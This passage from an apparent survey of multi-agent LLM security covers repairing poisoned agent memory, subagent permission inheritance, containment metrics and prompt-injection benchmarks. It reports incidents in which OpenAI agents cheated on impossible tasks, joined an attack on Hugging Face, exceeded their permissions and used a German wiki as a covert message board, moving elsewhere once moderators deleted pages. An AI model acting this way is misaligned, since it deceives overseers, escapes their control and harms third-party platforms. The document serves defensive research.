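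Deletion can also be too broad, because an item derived from a false claim may still be correct, for instance if the coder also fixed an unrelated error while installing 4.2. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports that rebuilding every derived item took 10.8 operations per episode, while a selective method took 6.0 and still repaired 97 to 100% of the outdated state.

### Running affected steps again

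A third method, described in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), deletes the faulty memories, follows recorded dependencies forward and re-runs only the affected steps that the final answer needs. It spares any step with at least one source outside the affected part. Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the method in 150 cases of shopping, travel booking and customer support.

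To see whether a repair lasted, they loaded the repaired memory into a fresh system and asked the last question again. In the table, "right both times" combines the first two results into a share of all cases.

| Method | Right after repair | Of these, wrong when asked again | Right both times | Sound memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
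| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model choose the repairs | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Re-run selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Re-run nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Re-running selected steps gave the most correct answers right after the repair. Re-running nearly everything gave the most lasting results, though it took about four times as many model calls. The selective method did worst with outdated memories, where the error returned in 78.1% of repaired cases.

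The rule for sparing steps is lenient, since a single sound source is enough even if it supports only part of the content, but removing the rule hardly changed the recurrence rate (26.5%). The amount of work repeated seems to matter more. For the payment program, the extra calls would be worth making.

These results come from single agents, and Wang and colleagues identified the faulty memories for every method. A network would first have to find them itself.

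### Actions that cannot be reversed

Neither deletion nor re-running can undo the payments customers made while the program had a security hole. If someone stole card numbers during that week, the shop can only compensate, which means taking further action to limit the harm, such as asking banks to replace the cards.

*MemTX* (2026) includes this distinction in its repair procedure. It revokes beliefs that rest on a withdrawn record and quarantines summaries and shared copies until it can rebuild them. It compensates for tool actions marked as reversible and logs the others as irreversible effects. But each tool's mark is fixed, and reversibility can change over time. For example, a refund may be easy to cancel at first but impossible once the money has arrived.

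Delaying such actions is safer than compensating for them afterwards. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Cordon, a system that holds outgoing actions in an outbox and checks their combined effect before releasing them. The shop could hold changes to the live program this way, but not customers' payments, which have to go through at once.

### Repairing shared memory

Shared memory makes repair harder because several agents may have copied an entry before anyone corrected it. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* proposes a coordinated rollback that removes a false premise from every agent's active memory. The agents' beliefs and references to evidence must be compatible afterwards, but their histories can differ.

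There is little evidence for such systems. Yang and colleagues list self-healing memory and governed shared memory among the defences, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found only 27 that dealt with rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded, how much state it lost and what it cost. The survey also found no distributed rollback for shared memory.

Zhao and colleagues disconnected copies of a memory store during a repair and then reconnected them. The repair took 12% longer and left no outdated items in use. Overlapping repairs took 86% longer and also left no outdated items in use. The researchers assumed complete provenance in both tests.

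If a company has trained a model on its agents' past work, the false claim may also remain in the model's weights. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, repairing only the store barely changed the model's learned behaviour, while retraining only the model left 83.4% of later actions relying on outdated information. Both problems were resolved only when the store was repaired and the model was retrained.

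### What new agents inherit

Many agents can create subagents for parts of a task. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) found that a subagent may inherit its parent's memory without restriction and gain access to resources its role does not need. Its copy of the memory can also go out of date as soon as the parent learns something new. They demonstrated these weaknesses in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, and confirmed them with models from five more vendors.

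*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found similar inheritance in command-line coding agents. In all 45 test runs, a subagent could write outside its workspace exactly when its parent could. Stopping a task by its identifier was also unreliable.

If the web shop's researcher had created a subagent to monitor new releases, isolating the researcher would not necessarily stop the subagent. It might still treat 4.2 as safe and have access to the project file. By default, in the authority model of Cai and colleagues, only an agent's direct parent or the main agent at the top may stop it. With the researcher isolated, the main agent would have to stop the subagent, and would need a list of all subagents to do so.

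Cai and colleagues propose a registry of each agent's permissions, memory limited to what the agent's role needs, and a protocol that uses revision numbers to keep copies up to date. The registry is probably the most useful of the three for recovery, because operators cannot revoke permissions they do not know about.

### Testing for complete recovery

An empty list of remaining faults is weak evidence that a repair is complete, because the list can include only faults that someone has found. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining faulty state and recording its lineage before deleting anything, since deletion may destroy the evidence needed to find the rest. Verification should then test whether the fault still influences the agents, not just whether one visible record is gone.

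Superficial tests can be badly misleading. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, checking only the format of rebuilt items wrongly passed 88.6% of outdated ones, and checking only task performance passed 29.8%. Using the full set of checks passed none. For the web shop, a reasonable set of tests would be:

- **Memory:** Fresh agents that load the repaired project file recommend 4.3, even when the question is worded differently.
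- **Program:** A scan of the live payment program finds no version with a security hole on the publisher's list.
- **Authority:** The researcher's old tokens, and those of any agents it created, no longer work.
- **Outside effects:** For every external action since the first false message, the shop has recorded a reversal, compensation or a person's decision to accept the result.
- **Preserved work:** Unrelated features still pass the tests they passed before the repair.

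The memory test needs many repetitions because language models do not always give the same answer. If the false claim still returned in 10% of runs, ten trials would miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The shop would need 29 trials to bring that risk below 5%. Even then, a forgotten copy could influence a task that the questions did not cover, so the shop should keep checking new messages and files for 4.2 after the researcher returns to work.

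## How containment is measured

Containment is how well a defence limits a fault's reach, duration and damage. For a false claim, reach is the share of agents that adopt it at any time during a run. Duration is the time until every agent and shared file is free of the claim, and damage is the claim's effect on the final result. Tests after a repair show whether the claim is gone, but not how far it spread before the repair.

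Reach can exceed the highest coverage, because coverage counts only the agents that hold the claim at a given moment. If the web shop's coder adopts "4.2 is safe" in round 2 and drops it in round 3, just as the reviewer adopts it, coverage never exceeds 25% but reach is 50%.

*Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma and King, 2025) compares this kind of spread to a "blast radius" and calls for benchmarks that measure it. Most figures reported so far measure only part of it. Xie and colleagues' attack success rate, the share of tasks with an infected final result, measures damage. G-Safeguard's rate, the share of agents that misbehave or answer wrongly, is closer to coverage at the end of a run, while a detector's AUC measures neither damage nor coverage.

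### Two defences over 100 runs

Suppose two defences each face 100 outside attacks on a network of five honest agents. Defence A stops 80 attacks at entry, but the other 20 infect all five agents and corrupt the final result. Defence B lets every attack infect two agents but always keeps the false content out of the final result.

| Measure | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an infected result | 20% | 0% |
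| Agents infected, over all runs | 20% | 40% |
| Runs with at least one infected agent | 20% | 100% |
| Infected agents per affected run | 5 | 2 |

B looks perfect by the first measure but twice as bad as A by the second. A's two rates are equal only because each of its attacks infects either every agent or none.

B is better if the agents can do harm only through the final result. But if they keep memories or can act before the run ends, B leaves 200 infected agents to repair, while A leaves 100. B's perfect score also doesn't prove that it stops every attack, because a defence that let 3% of attacks reach the result would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all of them in 100 runs (0.97¹⁰⁰).

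Accounting for how long infections last could reverse the ranking again. If each run lasts ten rounds and infections begin in the second, A's infected agents each hold the false claim for nine rounds, for a total of 900 of the 5,000 agent-rounds (18%). B's total is 200 (4%) if it corrects its two agents after one round, but 1,800 (36%) if it never corrects them.

### Why a halted network can look safe

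A network that halts as soon as an attack begins has an attack success rate of zero, but such runs count as failures under safe completion, as in Xie and colleagues' tests of AGrail.

*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 1,356 test cases for six existing agent networks. Each case combines a task in mathematics, programming, science or medicine with one of 28 attacks. The attacks enter through an agent's inputs, its standing instructions or its messages. They try to make the network follow other instructions (hijacking), fail at its task (disruption) or reveal confidential data (exfiltration). The researchers chose difficult tasks that agents can divide up, because one unaffected agent could solve an easy task alone, which would hide the damage.

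Hijacking never succeeded against the network CAMEL on medical questions, but CAMEL answered only 7% of these questions correctly even without an attack. An and colleagues suggest that it may fail to carry out the planted instructions rather than resist them.

The next table shows hijacking attacks on MetaGPT in programming tasks. A result counts as usable if the program passes its tests. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

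| Defence | Usable results without attack | Usable results under attack | Successful attacks | Possible safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 30.6% | 79.4% | 0–20.6% |
| AGrail | 6.7% | 0.3% | 11.7% | 0–0.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 31.1% | 27.8% | 46.4% | 0–27.8% |
| Repeated task description | 51.1% | 51.9% | 10.0% | 41.9–51.9% |
| ACI-Sentinel | 44.4% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 42.5% |

The last column gives ranges because one run can produce a usable program and still carry out the attack. In a debate network, every hijacking attack on programming tasks succeeded, yet 34% of the programs passed their tests. If *u* is the share of usable results and *a* the share of successful attacks, safe completion is at least *u* − *a* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *u* and 1 − *a*. Scoring both outcomes together for each run would give the exact figure.

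Attack success alone can overstate how well a defence works. AGrail lowered the rate from 79.4% to 11.7%, but at most 0.3% of its runs ended safely, so the undefended network may well have done better. In the disruption tests, AGrail raised attack success from 79.6% to 96.9%, because an attacker who wants to disrupt a network also succeeds when the defence stops the network from finishing its work.

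ACI-Sentinel, An and colleagues' own defence, removes everything from an agent's state that the task does not require. It did very well in MetaGPT, but in the network AgentVerse it raised the success rate of disruption attacks from 60% to 74%. Repeating the task description also had mixed effects, raising the success rate of exfiltration attacks on MetaGPT from 60% to 72%. A defence tested against only one kind of attack may therefore make another kind more successful.

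ACIArena also has a measure of spread, the propagation vulnerability index:

PVI = ∑ᵢ (*Lᵢ* / ∑ⱼ *Lⱼ*) × ASRᵢ

Here ASRᵢ is the attack success rate when agent *i* is compromised, and *Lᵢ* is the agent's distance from the final answer. In a chain of planner, researcher, coder and reviewer, the distances are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If attacks from these positions succeed 10%, 20%, 50% and 90% of the time, the index is 29%. Reversing the rates raises it to 56%, although the plain average is 42.5% in both cases. A high index means that attacks succeed even from agents far from the final answer. The index doesn't measure how many agents an attack infects, so it would not count the two agents that defence B loses in every run.

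### Refusals and failed attempts

An attack can also fail because the agents are not capable of carrying it out. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from refusal in *TAMAS*, a benchmark with 300 attack tasks and 100 harmless ones. It uses a team of four agents in each of five fields: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. A language model, helped by records of tool use, classifies each response to an attack as an immediate refusal, a delayed refusal, a failed attempt or a successful attack.

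In the framework Magentic-One, attacks by colluding agents succeeded 2 to 12% of the time, depending on the language model. None of the ten models refused, so the remaining attacks were attempted but failed. A more capable model might have succeeded in many of them. The success rate was also lower because several attacks counted as failures when one colluding agent completed the malicious task but the other did not.

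The benchmark's overall robustness score is the harmonic mean of a safety score *s* and the share of harmless tasks completed, *h*:

2*sh* / (*s* + *h*)

GPT-4 in Magentic-One, for example, has a safety score of 35.4 and completes 69% of harmless tasks (*h*), which gives a robustness score of 46.8. A network that refused all work would score zero. But *h* is measured in runs without attacks, so it would not penalise a network that worked normally until an attack and then halted. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score, 80.7, in one CrewAI set-up, and Kavathekar and colleagues attribute its good results there largely to frequent refusals.

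Both benchmarks tested older models, such as GPT-4o, so their counting methods are more useful than their rates, which are a poor guide to current networks.

### An audit of 44 evaluations

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of agent networks. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, but only 16 also tested a defence.

Thirteen works compute an attack success rate, but they differ in what they count and which cases they include. The defence studies described earlier also differ in these ways; for example, Abedini and colleagues count answers, while Xie and colleagues count tasks. A 60% rate may therefore describe different events in different studies. Yang and colleagues recommend naming the unit, as in "per-run" or "per-message" attack success rate, and stating exactly what counts as success. Only 18 of the 44 works give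 the exact number of agents, which a reader needs to convert a share of agents into a count.

A failure in an agent network might have happened even without interaction between the agents. The audit calls a failure "inherited" if it remains largely unchanged without the interaction, and "amplified" if interaction makes it more likely or more harmful. If an attack succeeds in 60% of network runs, the network adds 5 percentage points when the attack succeeds against 55% of single agents, but 50 points when it succeeds against 10%. Of the 21 works that studied inherited or amplified effects, only six compared networks with single agents in this way.

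Some failures, such as collusion, cannot occur with a single agent. To study them, researchers can compare the network with a version in which the relevant relation between agents is changed, for instance by removing a link. Of 36 works on such effects, 12 included this comparison.

Detailed logs don't establish cause either. Twenty works recorded full traces of the agents' actions, but only one of these reports an explicit graph of which events depended on which. For the web shop, an ordinary trace might show that the researcher sent a message and that the coder later installed 4.2. A dependency graph would also show whether the coder used that message in deciding to install it. To confirm the cause, the shop could replay the run without the message.

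Of the 44 works, 42 fix the network's membership in advance, and the other two allow limited creation of new agents under one administrator. The evaluations therefore provide little evidence of how a defence handles unfamiliar agents that join the network, which is one of the hardest cases for trust scores.

### Counting infections one meeting at a time

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) avoids some of these problems in measuring the spread of ideas or goals that lead an agent to pass them on. In each meeting, an infected agent exchanged messages with a new one. Software then erased their conversation histories, so only stored files could carry the idea to the next meeting. An agent counted as infected if its files contained both the idea and instructions likely to make it spread the idea further.

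If each meeting infects the other agent with probability *p*, the infection tends to grow when an infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. In tests where the idea included an action to carry out, agents that had stored it in the file that shapes their standing instructions infected 55% of the agents they met, compared with 17% for agents that had stored it elsewhere. Growth would take about two meetings per infected agent in the first case and six in the second, a difference that a simple count of infected agents would not show.

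Some messages infected new agents at a steady rate over ten meetings even as the original ideology faded, so a monitor that searched only for that ideology would have reported a decline.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome it. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to remove the idea from their files. But like the vaccine memories, the warning describes a recognisable pattern, so it would probably not help against the recommendation in 4.2.

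### Incidents in deployed networks

The best-documented case of agents in operation influencing each other is the unauthorised message board that Wu and colleagues discuss. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the board joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate all these agents from each other. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI agreed the scope with them in advance and could remove non-public information from their report, but the basic facts are well established.

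The size of the cascade depends on which agents are counted. Once the attack had gathered pace, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined it. About 58% of all the agents that used the board took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and fewer than 4% of them took part.

Some of the agents' shared behaviour may not have spread between them. Many had impossible tasks and so had the same reason to cheat. They also shared a mistaken belief about how an automated scorer would check their work, but several may have formed it independently from a published paper. The attack is better evidence of spread, because hundreds of agents switched to it after others had posted their progress on the board.

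The case exposes a gap in most of the defences tested so far, which inspect or cut known links between agents. Here the developers had intended no links. A detector trained to find one compromised agent would also have been poorly suited to this group, because no outside attacker controlled any of the agents.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes a related case on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki. Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which had used the wiki as a message board for about two months. OpenAI confirmed the incident, but the number of edits comes from the researchers. That number is a count of messages, so it does not show how many agents adopted what they read.

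When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages, the agents tried to continue elsewhere. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. From this circumstantial evidence, the researchers infer that the company had shut the agents down. If they are right, isolating the agents contained the exchange after removing messages had failed to.

The reports about other websites are weaker evidence of spread. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the same researchers identified at least 12 more sites where agents "seemingly built by OpenAI" had acted without authorisation, in some cases to communicate with each other. Wikimedia has said that OpenAI agents made unauthorised edits to its wikis (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). An unauthorised edit shows that an agent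 exceeded its permissions, but not that it influenced another agent.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026, had a security breach four days later and had largely wound down by 6 February, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading messages there but no evidence of very successful spread. In their own simulated version of the site, messages developed by the same methods as before also failed to spread. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts weakened the messages' effect.

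Even a wave of similar posts on Moltbook might not mean that a message had spread from agent to agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people had bypassed the site's checks on who was an agent and run large campaigns of spam and planted instructions. The agents' behaviour also depended on configuration files that people had written, so agents might post the same message because their owners had given them similar instructions.

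*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a survey that found about 15,300 instances of planted instructions in 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one in 78,000. This figure measures only how often agents may encounter such instructions. The paper also found that the main use of hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub was by developers directing their own agents. A quarantine rule that held back all such text would therefore often block legitimate instructions.
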